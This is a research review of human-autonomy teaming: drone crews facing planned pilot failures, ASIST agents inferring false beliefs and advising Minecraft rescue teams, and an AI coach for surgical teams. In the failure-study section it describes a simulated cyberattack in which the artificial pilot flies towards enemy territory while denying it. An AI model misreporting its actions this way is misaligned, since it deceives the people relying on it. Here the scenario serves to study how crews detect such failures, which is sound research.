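A 2026 review, *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, still cites these results, listing lower CAST scores and difficulty reorganising as weaknesses of teams that include an artificial agent. A current language model could understand much freer wording than this pilot could, but it would still have to work out which teammate needs a piece of information and when.

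### Who was really flying

Only ten of the 102 crews in the four main experiments had a working artificial pilot.

| Experiment | Crews | Pilot | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the pilot | 20 | Human participant, whom half the crews believed to be a program | How expecting a machine changes people's behaviour |
| Three kinds of pilot | 30 | Working agent in 10 crews, novice in 10, expert experimenter in 10 | How this agent affected a crew |
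| First failure study | 22 | Hidden experimenter | How people respond to planned failures |
| Second failure study | 30 | Hidden experimenter | How communication and trust change when failures begin |

Researchers call the hidden-human method "Wizard of Oz". Cooke argued in a 2019 presentation that it lets concerns about teamwork guide the development of agents. An experimenter can also make the pilot misunderstand a message at the same target for every crew, which would be hard to arrange with a working agent. But these studies cannot show how often a real agent would fail. In four missions, for instance, the working artificial pilot stopped interacting, which nobody had scripted.

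The first experiment tested whether just believing that the pilot is a program affects a crew. All the pilots were ordinary participants who could write freely. People who believed the pilot was a program rated it as a better teammate, but *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams* reports that their crews planned less and processed targets less efficiently. Some of the effects that researchers see with an artificial pilot may therefore come from people's expectations of it.

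It is uncertain how firmly people held this belief. When the researchers asked afterwards whether they had ever suspected the pilot was human, 90% of those who had heard it was a program said yes. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the question may have prompted that answer.

### Failures on purpose

McNeese, Demir and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describe the first failure study. Its 22 crews flew ten missions over two sessions, one or two weeks apart. A trained experimenter played the pilot using a vocabulary similar to the working agent's. The crews faced three kinds of failure:

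- In an automation failure, the pilot or photographer lost information from a display, such as the drone's altitude. A teammate had to supply it so that the crew could take a good photo within 400 seconds.
- In an autonomy failure, the pilot misunderstood some or all of the information about a waypoint, or flew on before the photographer had taken the picture. The people had to repeat the correct information or send the pilot back.
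- In a simulated cyberattack, the pilot flew towards enemy territory while denying that it was going there. The crew succeeded if someone noticed and alerted an intelligence contact, played by an experimenter.

Autonomy failures are the closest of the three to a breakdown in the pilot's plan model. When the pilot leaves a target too early, it starts on the next one while its teammates are still working on the first. Since the pilot does not detect this mismatch, the people have to detect and repair it.

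During the cyberattack, the mismatch signal was that what the pilot wrote differed from where the drone was going. During training, the experimenters had pointed out the dangerous waypoint to the navigator and explained whom to alert. The attack therefore tested whether people would notice a threat they already knew about, and real attacks may come without such warning.

### How often the crews recovered

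Lematta analysed 19 of the 22 crews and grouped them by performance. Each crew faced 19 failures, with two in every mission from the second to the ninth and three in the tenth. The percentages below are calculated from Lematta's averages per mission. They are ranges because it is unclear whether those averages include the first mission, which had no failures.

| Crews | Failures overcome per mission | Approximate recovery rate |
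|---|---|---|
| High-performing (5) | 1.80 | 85–95% |
| Middle-performing (7) | 1.43 | 68–75% |
| Low-performing (7) | 1.15 | 54–60% |
| All 19 | 1.42 | 67–75% |

The groups were bound to differ somewhat, because the number of failures a crew overcame helped determine its group. The overall rate may also be slightly too high, since the analysis excluded one crew for extremely poor performance.

Crews handled the cyberattack less well than the other failures. As the missions went on, they overcame more automation failures but fewer autonomy failures. In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues measured how much of each mission a crew spent working out a new way of operating and putting it into practice. They also found that crews coped better with automation failures.

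Demir and colleagues suggest three reasons. A pilot's odd behaviour takes longer to recognise as a failure than a blank display does. People may also have trusted the pilot too much and doubted themselves, so they let the error continue.

The schedule of failures may also explain the decline. In missions two to four, the pilot completely misunderstood the information once, partly misunderstood it once and left too early once. In the last six missions, it completely misunderstood the information once, partly misunderstood it twice and left too early three times. If early departures or partial misunderstandings are harder to correct than complete misunderstandings, crews could have recovered less often without getting worse at handling the pilot.

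Two crews from the final mission illustrate the difference communication can make. The stronger crew exchanged more messages than the weaker one during each kind of failure and overcame them all, including the cyberattack. The weaker crew overcame the automation failure by communicating, but its navigator sent no messages during the autonomy failure. During the cyberattack, its photographer either did not notice the problem or did not realise what the others needed to know. The two crews were chosen for their contrasting results, so the comparison cannot show how common either pattern was.

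Lematta also counted messages that were new to a crew in their content, sender or recipient, leaving out routine messages about targets. High-performing crews sent about 46 of these per mission, middle-performing crews about 22 and low-performing crews about 36, so trying new ways of communicating was not enough by itself to make a crew perform well. New messages became less common after the first session but increased again in the last mission, when the cyberattack happened.

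### Whom people keep informed after a failure

McNeese and colleagues asked the crews in the first failure study about their trust in the pilot after the fourth and tenth missions. Low-performing crews trusted the pilot less than the others did, and trust in it fell over time in all three groups. These findings seem to conflict with the suggestion that people trusted the pilot too much, but both could be true if they began with too much trust and lost it as the failures continued.

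The second failure study, *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* (Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, 2021), examined whether people would keep sending information to a pilot that had failed them. Thirty crews each flew one routine mission followed by four with failures. The new problems included a one-way communication cut and a gradual loss of power to all the screens. The hidden experimenter answered questions about the pilot's own role but never volunteered information.

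Once the failures began, the two people volunteered more information to each other and less to the pilot. They also trusted each other more and the pilot less. This could make a breakdown last longer, because a pilot with a faulty model of the plan needs its teammates' corrections. But all the crews flew the routine mission first, so some of the change may have come from practice. The pilot also never volunteered information, so the study cannot show whether people would have kept informing a pilot that did.

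## Search-and-rescue teams in Minecraft

In 2019, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began the Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) research programme. In its main experiments, three people searched a damaged building in the video game Minecraft while software agents observed them. In later experiments, the agents also advised the team. Unlike the artificial drone pilot, which had its own job on the crew, these agents did none of the rescuing.

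According to DARPA's *ASIST*, the agency wanted agents that could infer their human partners' goals and knowledge, predict what they would need, and help maintain the team's shared models. Elliott and Sandberg's (2021) briefing on the programme, *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)*, broke the problem into three steps: an agent would learn how human teams share an understanding of their task, detect when the members' understandings did not match, and decide when and how to intervene.

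Agents observed single players in Study 1 and silently observed teams in Study 2. They began to give advice in Study 3, and the task changed to bomb disposal in Study 4. Six groups of computer scientists each built an agent, so the programme compared six designs on the same teams or the same task.

### Planting a disagreement

*Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes Study 2, in which 64 teams each played two 15-minute missions in the same virtual building, with victims and rubble in different places each time. The players talked over a voice link and could choose to be a medic, engineer or searcher. A medic could rescue a regular victim alone, for 10 points. A critical victim was worth 50 points, but all three players had to gather to wake the victim before a medic could start treatment.

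Researchers usually cannot tell exactly what each member of a team believes, so they cannot check whether an agent's inferences about those beliefs are right. Freeman and colleagues solved this by giving the players different information, so they knew in advance where the players' beliefs would differ.

Some of the differences were in the maps. All three maps showed the victims and rubble in one section of the building. Each map also showed the contents of a section that the other two left blank, and some sections were blank on every map. So a player might know about a blocked corridor that the others would discover only when they reached it.

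Players could put down numbered marker blocks to tell teammates what was in a room, and each player's screen showed a legend explaining the numbers. One player in every team had a legend with two of the meanings swapped, which created a sharper conflict.

| Marker | Legend for two players | Legend for the third player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No victim here | Regular victim here |
| 2 | Regular victim here | No victim here |
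| 3 | Critical victim here | Critical victim here |

Nobody told the players that their legends might differ, so both believe they agree, as Clark and his son did with the shell. If Red searches an empty room and leaves marker 1 at the door, Blue, who has the swapped legend, goes in to look for a victim who isn't there. If Red finds a regular victim and leaves marker 2, Blue walks past a person who needs help.

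The helicopter pilots' monitors checked whether teammates were following different plans. In Minecraft, players could agree on the plan and still fail to coordinate because they interpreted the same sign differently. An agent that assumed every player gave the signs the same meaning would be wrong about at least one of them, so it needed a separate model of each player's beliefs.

Freeman and colleagues also varied how much the players could plan together. Before the second mission, half the teams had three minutes to discuss their approach, while the other half spent the time on maths problems.

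### Four questions for the agents

Freeman and colleagues tested the agents on 24 missions that they had withheld from the groups during development. The agents had to answer four questions.

| Question | When | Result of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| What will the team's final score be? | Minutes 4, 9 and 14 | Zero on the scale used |
| Which player has which map? | Minutes 4, 9 and 14 | 1 in 6 |
| Which player has the swapped legend? | Minutes 4, 9 and 14 | 1 in 3 |
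| Will the player with the swapped legend enter a room that a teammate has marked? | Whenever this came up | A random choice between yes and no |

The question about entering rooms is a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to study theory of mind in children. Sally puts a toy in one place and leaves, and Anne moves it. A child passes by predicting that Sally will look for the toy where she left it. In Minecraft, the agent has to predict that Blue will act on what Blue thinks the marker means, even though the agent knows what Red meant by it.

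The six agents used different methods. Geib, whose earlier work on abandoned plans appears above, led a group that explained players' behaviour with a grammar of actions. Other groups used neural networks, stories about the team, or probabilistic models of each player's beliefs. No agent was consistently the best.

The agents beat guessing in nearly all cases. Their average advantage over guessing across the four tests was 0.35, compared with 0.47 for human observers. These averages combine percentages of correct answers with a different scale for the predicted score, so 0.35 does not mean 35 percentage points better than chance. The human average was also higher than every agent's result on each test.

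The agents came closest to the human observers in predicting the final score and working out who had which map. They were furthest behind in identifying the swapped legend and predicting which rooms its owner would enter, the tests that depended most on recognising a false belief.

The agents' accuracy improved during a mission on the final score and legend questions. The final score gets easier to predict as time runs out because there are fewer points left to win. The improvement on the legend question is more interesting because it suggests that the agents learned from seeing more markers and more reactions to them. They did not reliably improve on the map question. Other researchers in the programme found that players often ignored their maps, so the agents may have had little to learn from.

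In the legend test, every team had exactly one player with a swapped legend, so the task was only to identify that player. An agent on a real team would first have to work out whether anyone was mistaken at all. The test cannot measure how often an agent would raise a false alarm, because it included no teams without a disagreement.

### Why compare agents with human observers?

An agent that does better than guessing has learned something, but it might still have missed most of the available evidence. A perfect score is an unfair target because players' behaviour may not reveal what they know.

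Huang (2023) uses Study 1 to explain the case for a human baseline. In that study, 57 people each searched the building alone. Some players learned that a device beeped once at the door of a room with only low-risk victims and twice if the room held a high-risk victim. Some learned only that high-risk victims were worth more points and took longer to treat. Others learned neither. The agents had to infer each player's training from the player's actions.

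According to Elliott and Sandberg, the agents were right 69–80% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. It is hard to tell from these figures alone whether 80% is good, because an untrained player might work out what the beeps mean or happen to visit the right rooms, and a trained player might ignore the device. If a player's behaviour shows no trace of whether they were trained, no observer could tell.

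Huang therefore uses people's answers to judge how well an agent can reasonably be expected to do. If people and agents both do badly, the evidence may be missing, as it perhaps was for the maps. If only the agent does badly, the evidence is probably there and the agent is failing to use it. People can also explain how they reached an answer, which may help designers, although Huang warns that these explanations are not always reliable.

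A human baseline depends on who the people are and what they see. The three observers in Study 1 were graduate students who had worked on the programme for more than six months and watched over 20 practice videos. Study 2 used three observers for most questions and two for the question about entering rooms. These observers watched video and listened to the players talk, while the agents mainly used the game's record of events. Some of the human advantage may therefore come from better information rather than better reasoning. For example, a person who hears Blue ask "Why did you mark this one?" has a clue that is missing from a list of positions and markers.

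### Working out who has the swapped legend

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2023) had one of the agents, ToMCAT, make this inference by tracking which victims each player could see and which markers the player then put down. If a player sees a victim and places marker 1, that suggests the player has the swapped legend, while marker 2 suggests the common one.

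ToMCAT starts with a one-in-three probability that each player has the swapped legend, then updates it with Bayes' rule. Suppose players follow their own legend 80% of the time. Green sees a regular victim and puts down marker 2. The probability that Green has the swapped legend falls from 33% to 11%, and the probabilities for Red and Blue each rise to 44%, because one of the three must have it. Blue then sees a regular victim and puts down marker 1. Blue's probability rises to 76%, Red's falls to 19% and Green's to 5%. ToMCAT learned from earlier missions how players used the markers, instead of assuming a figure such as 80%.

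Players may also discuss the markers and agree on what they mean. Blue might then use marker 2 for a victim despite having the swapped legend. ToMCAT therefore estimates both each player's original legend and the one the team has adopted. Wray and colleagues draw a similar distinction between what a teammate knows and what is common ground.

However, the program assumes that the team uses the same legend throughout the mission. If Blue discovers the mistake in the sixth minute and the team settles on one meaning, ToMCAT can't represent the change from disagreement to agreement. It can only revise its estimate of which legend the team has been using all along.

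Timing can also cause errors in ToMCAT's inferences. Soares and colleagues assume that a player's attention stays on a victim for about five seconds. If Green sees a victim, talks to Red for longer than that, and then places marker 2, ToMCAT may infer that Green is using the marker to mean the area is empty. Green used the marker correctly but looks like the player with the swapped legend.

Soares and colleagues trained and tested ToMCAT on 52 missions and compared it with human observers on another 12. It was significantly better than chance and did about as well as the observers. But with only 12 missions, each one changes the result by about eight percentage points, so the comparison could miss a substantial gap. In the larger evaluation by Freeman and colleagues, the agents did clearly worse than people on this question.

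Soares and colleagues used only each team's first mission. They reasoned that teams would often carry an agreed meaning into the second, which could make it impossible to infer who had originally received the swapped legend. But by then the legend would no longer be causing trouble. A correct answer to the test question identifies who received different information at the start, not necessarily who is confused now.

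### Agents that give advice

In Study 3 the players had fixed roles. A medic diagnosed injuries, an engineer cleared rubble, and a transporter moved victims quickly to the right treatment area. Each mission had two minutes of planning, then 15 minutes of searching. This time everybody had the same markers with the same meanings.

Each team had one of the six artificial advisers, a human adviser or no adviser. The artificial advisers sent text messages to one, two or all three players, who talked to one another by voice. *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023) reports that the human adviser watched the players on video and the artificial advisers received equivalent information from the game. None of the advisers knew where undiscovered victims were. *TRIBE* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues, 2026) reports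 usable data from 222 missions by 111 teams, which is about 14 teams for each of the eight conditions.

A University of Southern California group led by Pynadath, who had earlier worked on OVERSEER, built an adviser called ATOMIC. In *Inferring Player and Team Models in a Minecraft Search-and-Rescue Task*, Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2022) explain that they deliberately withheld information about the building and the victims from the agent because they wanted an adviser that could help with teamwork in any task. They gave it only general signals, such as how long the team had been idle, how evenly the players shared the talking, and how many requests a player had left unanswered.

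From these signals, ATOMIC estimates five qualities that it cannot observe directly:

- how well the players manage stress and frustration;
- how well they coordinate their actions;
- how well they keep up one another's motivation;
- how well they keep track of resources and conditions;
- how well they monitor and help their teammates.

ATOMIC therefore has no plan model. It can detect that Blue keeps ignoring Red's requests, but not that Red wants help with a critical victim while Blue thinks the team is still exploring.

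### When ATOMIC sends a message

ATOMIC had seven kinds of message, each with its own trigger.

| Message | When ATOMIC could send it |
|---|---|
| Congratulate a player | The player has moved a victim to a treatment area |
| Point out a player's lack of response | The player has met none of at least two requests from a teammate |
| Suggest that someone help a teammate | The teammate has at least five unanswered requests |
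| Ask whether something is wrong | The team has been mostly idle |
| Encourage exploration | It is early in the mission |
| Discourage exploration | It is late in the mission |
| Recall an earlier problem | Between missions, if a player spent a long time stuck on a trap |

When a trigger occurs, ATOMIC calculates how much each available message should improve the five qualities. Suppose ATOMIC initially estimates a 60% probability that the team is well coordinated, and Blue then ignores two requests from Red. If this happens in 20% of well-coordinated teams and 60% of poorly coordinated ones, the probability falls to 33%.

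Suppose also that pointing out the requests has a 30% chance of fixing poor coordination. Since there is a 67% chance that coordination is poor, sending this message should raise the chance of good coordination by 0.67 × 0.30, or about 20 percentage points. Congratulating Blue on moving a victim might have a 50% chance of fixing poor motivation. But if ATOMIC is 90% sure that the team is motivated, the expected gain is only 5 points, so ATOMIC would send the message about the requests instead.

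STEAM's pilots made a similar calculation before using the radio, but they weighed the drawbacks of sending a message against the harm that silence might do. Pynadath and colleagues instead assumed that ATOMIC's messages have a positive effect, so that it would send them, and let it use each kind only once per mission. They set the strengths of the effects by hand, using background knowledge and what they call "significant guesswork". ATOMIC can choose the most promising message only if messages help in the way the designers assumed.

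### How players responded

*Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) reports on 13 teams. Its closest measure of compliance is whether the problem that triggered a message became less frequent afterwards.

After ATOMIC pointed out that a player was not responding, unanswered requests became less frequent in 12 of 18 missions. Pynadath and colleagues take this as a sign that the message worked, but if each mission were equally likely to get better or worse without the message, at least 12 of 18 would improve about 12% of the time. ATOMIC also sent the message to teams with more unanswered requests than usual, and unusually high numbers often fall without help.

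The suggestion to help a teammate did worse. The problem it targeted became less frequent in only 2 of the 20 missions in which ATOMIC sent the suggestion. Pynadath and colleagues note that the total number of unanswered requests had almost no relationship to a team's score, so the players may have seen no reason to change. A request can also stop needing an answer, for instance because a victim has already been moved.

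In every mission in which ATOMIC congratulated a player, the team completed activities more often afterwards than before. But teams have to find victims before they can treat and move them, so they would probably complete more activities later in a mission even without the praise. Comparing the same team before and after a message cannot separate the message's effect from the normal course of the mission.

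### Scores with and without an adviser

The teams with ATOMIC had the lowest mission scores of any condition and were the worst at completing tasks they had started. They also put in the most collective effort by the programme's measure, more than even the teams with a human adviser. Pynadath and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the low scores. These players had generally done worse on earlier tests of game skill, and ATOMIC sent the fewest messages of any adviser and had no knowledge of the task.

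Across the whole experiment, teams with a human adviser did not score significantly better than teams with no adviser, even though the researchers had intended human advisers to be the standard for the artificial ones to match. Human advice may still have helped. With about 14 teams in each condition and scores that vary by roughly 150 points, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a true difference only if it was about 160 points or more, which is over a quarter of a typical score.

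Jalal-Kamali and colleagues later looked at whether advisers affected how the teams talked. Their program, TRIBE, sorted the mission transcripts into eight groups by the words the players used and ranked the groups by average score. It then tracked how each team moved between groups during a mission. Teams with a human adviser moved in much the same way as teams with none (p = 0.31), but teams with any of the six artificial advisers moved in significantly different ways. However, the test treated nine changes within each mission as independent, so it probably overstates how certain these differences are.

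The table compares the advisers. "Net change" is the percentage of messages followed by a move to a higher-ranked group minus the percentage followed by a move to a lower-ranked one.

| Adviser | Missions in the top three groups | Missions in the bottom three groups | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 5 | – |
| Human | 9 | 8 | +5.5 |
| ATOMIC | 9 | 13 | +12.5 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 13 | 7 | −1.8 |
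| Charles River Analytics | 15 | 11 | −0.4 |
| MIT and DOLL | 12 | 10 | −1.7 |
| SIFT | 12 | 11 | −1.9 |
| University of Arizona | 11 | 10 | −1.4 |

ATOMIC has the best net change despite its teams' low scores. That figure comes from only 80 messages, with 26 moves up and 16 moves down. Teams that start in a low-ranked group also have more room to rise, so some would probably have improved without any message.

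Jalal-Kamali and colleagues conclude that the teams without an adviser did well because they were stronger to begin with. Their evidence is weak because TRIBE grouped the teams by what they said during the missions, when the advisers were already sending messages, and the same analysis suggests that the artificial advisers changed how teams talked. The groups therefore cannot be used to determine what the teams were like beforehand. The skill tests that Pynadath and colleagues cite are better evidence that ATOMIC's teams started at a disadvantage, because the players took them before any adviser could affect the results.

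### Cheering, reminding and informing

Williams and colleagues sorted the artificial advisers' messages by content. A second paper, *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023), looked more closely at messages that motivated the team or informed it about the mission. The table shows how a team's score in the second mission was related to the share of each kind of message it received.

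| Content | Example | Share of all messages | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | "Great job adapting your behavior!" | 30% | −0.24 |
| What a player seems to think or need | A player seems to need help with a critical victim | 14% | −0.08 |
| Mission status | "There are 3 minutes left." | 7% | +0.25 |
| Useful information | Five victims are ready to be moved | 3% | +0.32 |

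The most common messages were thus associated with lower scores, and some of the rarest with higher ones. In one mission, an adviser sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times and the message praising the team for adapting 11 times. Players might start to ignore such an adviser, including any useful message it sent later.

Messages about what a player seemed to think were the most direct use of theory of mind. Williams and colleagues found that teams receiving more of them had lower scores (r = −0.29) and suggest that the messages may have interfered with the players' own understanding of one another. But the relationship almost disappeared when they measured these messages as a share of all messages instead of counting them, as the table shows. Struggling teams may also have prompted more of these messages, which would produce a negative correlation even if the messages did no harm.

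The same problem affects the other correlations. An adviser has more good news to report when the team is rescuing many victims. Each adviser also favoured certain kinds of message, so a kind of message may look helpful because a better adviser used it.

*Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2023) examined each adviser separately. Teams tended to have fewer markers on the ground when a larger share of ATOMIC's advice to them was about markers (r = −0.60). The advice may have backfired, or ATOMIC may have given it to teams that were already neglecting their markers. Bendell and colleagues describe their results as exploratory. They tested many combinations of adviser, message and outcome, with few teams for each adviser, so some of the relationships they found are probably due to chance.

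### Failing to infer and failing to help

In 2024, Adam Fouse of Aptima, the company that helped run and evaluate the experiments, assessed the programme in ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft*. He said that AI's ability to supply the right information at the right time "was a bit limited" and that AI as a real-time team member was still in the future. His assessment is not a measured result, but it is consistent with the scores from Study 3.

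An adviser can fail in this way for several reasons, and the team's score looks the same in each case. The adviser may not know what a player believes. It may know, but send a message the player doesn't need, or send a useful one too late. Or it may send a good message that the player is too busy to read.

Study 2 is evidence of a failure to infer, since the agents were worse than people at recognising false beliefs. Study 3 suggests that better inference would not have been enough, because its human advisers made no significant difference even though they presumably understood the players at least as well as the agents did. An adviser may also be right about a player and have nothing useful to add. If Blue is waiting beside a critical victim for the others, a message that Blue seems to need help is correct, but Blue already knows. Other messages, such as an announcement that three minutes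 are left, don't require the adviser to infer anyone's beliefs.

No study in the programme combined a known misunderstanding with an agent that could warn the team. In Study 2 the researchers knew which player misunderstood the markers, but the agents could not tell anyone. In Study 3 the agents could send messages, but all the players had the same legend. A combined experiment could give one player the swapped legend and have the adviser warn a random half of the teams in which it detected the problem. The researchers could then measure how often the adviser was right, how quickly it noticed the problem, and how many points a correct warning added.

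Advising a team is also different from belonging to it. An adviser can stay silent when it is unsure, and players who ignore a bad message lose only a few seconds. The robot at the hospital's east door can't avoid affecting others by doing nothing, because people are waiting for its stretchers.

A member has some advantages over an adviser. It can correct its own model and change what it is doing without persuading anybody, while an adviser succeeds only if a person takes its advice. A member can also learn from its mistakes, because somebody may shout at the robot if it sets off in the wrong direction, but nobody will correct a wrong belief that an adviser has not expressed. The results of ASIST are therefore a poor guide to how well the same agents would work as rescuers.

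### What later work has done with the data

The ASU Library Research Data Repository holds public datasets from Studies 2, 3 and 4, which researchers have continued to use since the programme's experiments ended. Some have tried to identify teams that need help while there is still time to give it. In *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue*, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and Pynadath (2025) grouped the transcripts from Study 3 as TRIBE later did. They could predict which of the eight groups a whole mission would belong to with 47% accuracy from the first tenth of its transcript, and with 76% accuracy from a third of it.

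Always choosing the largest group would have been right about 16% of the time, so the opening minutes contain useful information. But the program predicted how a team would talk, not how well it would perform. In the 2026 analysis, the groups accounted for only 18.5% of the variation in scores, or about 25% with improved methods. Longer excerpts also improve accuracy partly because they make up more of the transcript being predicted.

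Jalal-Kamali and colleagues propose that an adviser check a team after 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the mission, and intervene if the team seems likely to do badly and its members' profiles suggest that it needs help. They have not tested this on new teams. An adviser could use the method to decide which team to look at, but would still have to find out what was wrong. The lowest-scoring group, for example, tended to stand idle and divide its work unevenly, which could result from a misunderstanding about the plan, inexperience or a lack of interest in the game.

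In the 2026 paper, Jalal-Kamali and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3, an open language model from 2024, to label the groups by how their members communicated. The model labelled the worst group "Good Communication" until they gave it the scores. They acknowledge that stronger models or other methods might do better, and language models have improved a great deal since 2024.

Study 4 produced data from 1,160 missions in which teams of three had to find and defuse bombs. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) explains that players could now choose from a set of replies when an adviser sent them a message. An adviser can learn from these replies that its advice is wrong or unwanted, but AtomicOrchid's reject button showed that an agent can easily misread a reply that comes without a reason.

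The 2025 study found that players who had shown more potential for teamwork and for the task in measurements taken beforehand rated their advisers more highly. Team performance did not significantly affect these ratings, so they are a poor substitute for measuring whether advice helped. *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper by researchers from the programme, suggests that AI advisers could be particularly valuable to weaker teams. Study 3 does not settle this, because ATOMIC's relatively unskilled teams had the lowest scores but also the largest net improvement in how they talked.

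TRIBE's groups predicted scores much better in Study 4, where they accounted for 44% of the variation. Teams in that study could talk only when they met in a shop to plan, and they could return there to plan again. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues suggest that this gave them more opportunity to reconsider their strategy than the 17-minute missions of Study 3 did. The restriction on talking also means that the transcripts consist of planning rather than a mixture of plans, warnings and chatter. An agent may learn more about a team's intentions from a few minutes of planning than from a much longer recording of people at work, but planning talk alone would not reveal changes the team makes in the field without discussing them.

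*Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) tested a system in which language models replace the human members of a team, using a scenario from the programme with 35 victims to rescue. After each run, the simulated players fill in a survey similar to the one the human players completed. Such a system could let designers try out an adviser on many more teams than they could recruit. The results would apply to people only if the simulated players misunderstood one another and ignored unhelpful messages in the ways that people do.

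## Surgical teams and an automated coach

ATOMIC, one of the advisers in the Minecraft experiments, had no model of what the players were trying to do. Researchers at Rice University, Harvard Medical School and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have been working on an "AI Coach" for heart surgery that would watch the surgical team, infer what each member thinks the team is doing, and intervene when two members' understandings differ. *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (Seo, Shah and colleagues, 2021) develops the first step, a method for inferring these differences, and tests it on simulated teams.

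One of their scenarios concerns protamine, a drug that reverses the blood thinner heparin after the patient comes off the heart-lung machine. The anaesthetist has to give it gradually, over five to ten minutes, because some patients have a life-threatening reaction to it. But anaesthetists give heparin all at once, so a trainee may assume that protamine is given the same way. In a documented case, a trainee made this mistake despite a senior anaesthetist's supervision. A sterile drape separates the surgeon from the anaesthetist, so the surgeon may not see the mistake either.

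### From actions to mental models

The method has four parts:

- The task model sets out what the coach can observe, what each person can do, and how likely each action is to change the situation. In the protamine scenario, the coach observes whether the surgeon has asked for the drug, how much of it the patient has received, how many of the machine's tubes the surgeon has removed, and the patient's condition. Giving the whole dose at once causes a bad reaction 80% of the time.
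- A mental model is what one person takes the plan to be. Here it has two possible values, a gradual dose or a single one. The coach cannot observe it.
- A policy links a person's mental model to their actions. It gives the probability that someone with a particular mental model will take each action in a particular situation.
- The posterior is the probability of each mental model, given what the coach has seen the person do.

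By Bayes' rule, the posterior for one person is

P(x | actions) ∝ P(x) × π(a₁ | s₁, x) × π(a₂ | s₂, x) × …

where x is a mental model, P(x) is its probability beforehand, and π(a₁ | s₁, x) is the probability that a person with that mental model would take action a₁ in situation s₁. An action that is equally likely under both mental models leaves the estimate unchanged. The coach makes this calculation separately for each person and picks the most probable mental model for each. If these differ, it reports a misalignment.

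### Two nurses and one request

In the second scenario, a scrub nurse works beside the surgeon in the sterile area and cannot leave to fetch anything. A circulating nurse can fetch things but cannot enter the sterile area. Spare sutures are in a cabinet in the operating room, and spare scalpels are in a storage area next door. The coach can detect that the scrub nurse has asked for something, but not what.

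Suppose each nurse is equally likely at first to have sutures or a scalpel in mind. The surgeon is about to start stitching when the scrub nurse makes a request, and the circulating nurse then takes two steps towards the storage area. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Observation | Probability if the nurse has sutures in mind | Probability if the nurse has a scalpel in mind | Coach's estimate for that nurse |
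|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub nurse makes a request just before stitching | 0.6 | 0.2 | Sutures, 75% |
| Circulating nurse steps towards the storage area | 0.2 | 0.7 | Scalpel, 78% |
| Circulating nurse takes a second step | 0.2 | 0.7 | Scalpel, 92% |

The coach reports a misalignment because the nurses' most probable mental models differ. From the coach's own probabilities, the chance that the nurses disagree is 0.75 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0.08, or about 71%. It would have made the same report if the chance had been 51% or 99%.

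The calculation treats the nurses' mental models as independent, so the coach starts with a 50% chance that they disagree. In practice, a nurse who hears a request usually understands it. If the coach started with a 95% chance that the nurses agree, the same observations would leave only a 12% chance that they disagree, and the most likely explanation would be that both want a scalpel. The helicopter pilots' monitors similarly favored agreement, because they chose the hypothesis on which the teammates agreed most.

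### Simulated operations

Seo and colleagues simulated each scenario 300 times. All the surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses were programs, and the coach had access in advance to the policies that controlled them.

In the protamine scenario, the surgeon always expected a gradual dose, while the trainee had a 50% chance of believing that the dose should go in all at once. This produced a misalignment in 155 of the 300 runs. The coach had to decide at the moment the surgeon asked for the drug, before the trainee could make the mistake. It detected 119 of the 155 misalignments, a recall of 76.8%.

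The coach was right in 66.3% of all runs. Seo and colleagues do not report its precision, but these figures imply about 65 false alarms in the 145 runs without a misalignment, and a precision of about 65%. The researchers argue that false alarms matter less when lives are at stake. But misalignments were unusually common in the simulation. If only 1% of real operations had a misalignment and the coach performed equally well, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

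The coach's only evidence at that moment was how much the trainee had talked. Trainees could ask for supervision or give an update before the surgeon's request, and Seo and colleagues programmed those who understood the task to do so more often. The recall of 76.8% therefore shows that the method can recover a pattern built into the simulation, but not that quiet trainees in real operating rooms are more likely to be mistaken.

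When the coach was given the whole run, including how the trainee gave the drug, it identified every misalignment. By then it was too late to prevent the mistake, but the result could still be useful in a review. In 31 runs, the trainee gave the whole dose at once and the patient did not react, so the team might otherwise never have noticed the mistake.

The nurses' scenario shows a similar trade-off between accuracy and delay. Of the 300 runs, 271 included a request. The coach's recall was 75.9% when given two time steps from before the request and five from after it, and 98.5% when given the full run, which averaged about 30 steps. Seo and colleagues don't report precision or false alarms for this scenario.

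### Learning how team members behave

The 2021 method required the team's true policies, which nobody can provide for a real surgical team. It also assumed that a person's mental model stays the same throughout the task, so it could not represent somebody changing plans halfway through. Seo and Unhelkar addressed both problems in *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2022) with BTIL, a program that learns from recordings of a team at work.

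They illustrate it with a game called Movers, in which Alice and Rob have to carry boxes that are too heavy for one person. If Alice goes to the top-left box while Rob goes to the bottom-left one, neither box moves. The recordings show where the two went, but not which box each of them had in mind. People label these intended targets in some of the recordings, and BTIL fills in the rest by repeating two steps:

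1. It estimates how each person acts when heading for each target, and how often they switch targets.
2. It uses those estimates to work out the unlabelled targets, taking into account what the person did before and after each moment.

BTIL stops when its estimates converge. It does not need recordings of good teamwork, because if Alice and Rob walk to different boxes, it can model them as two sensible people with different targets.

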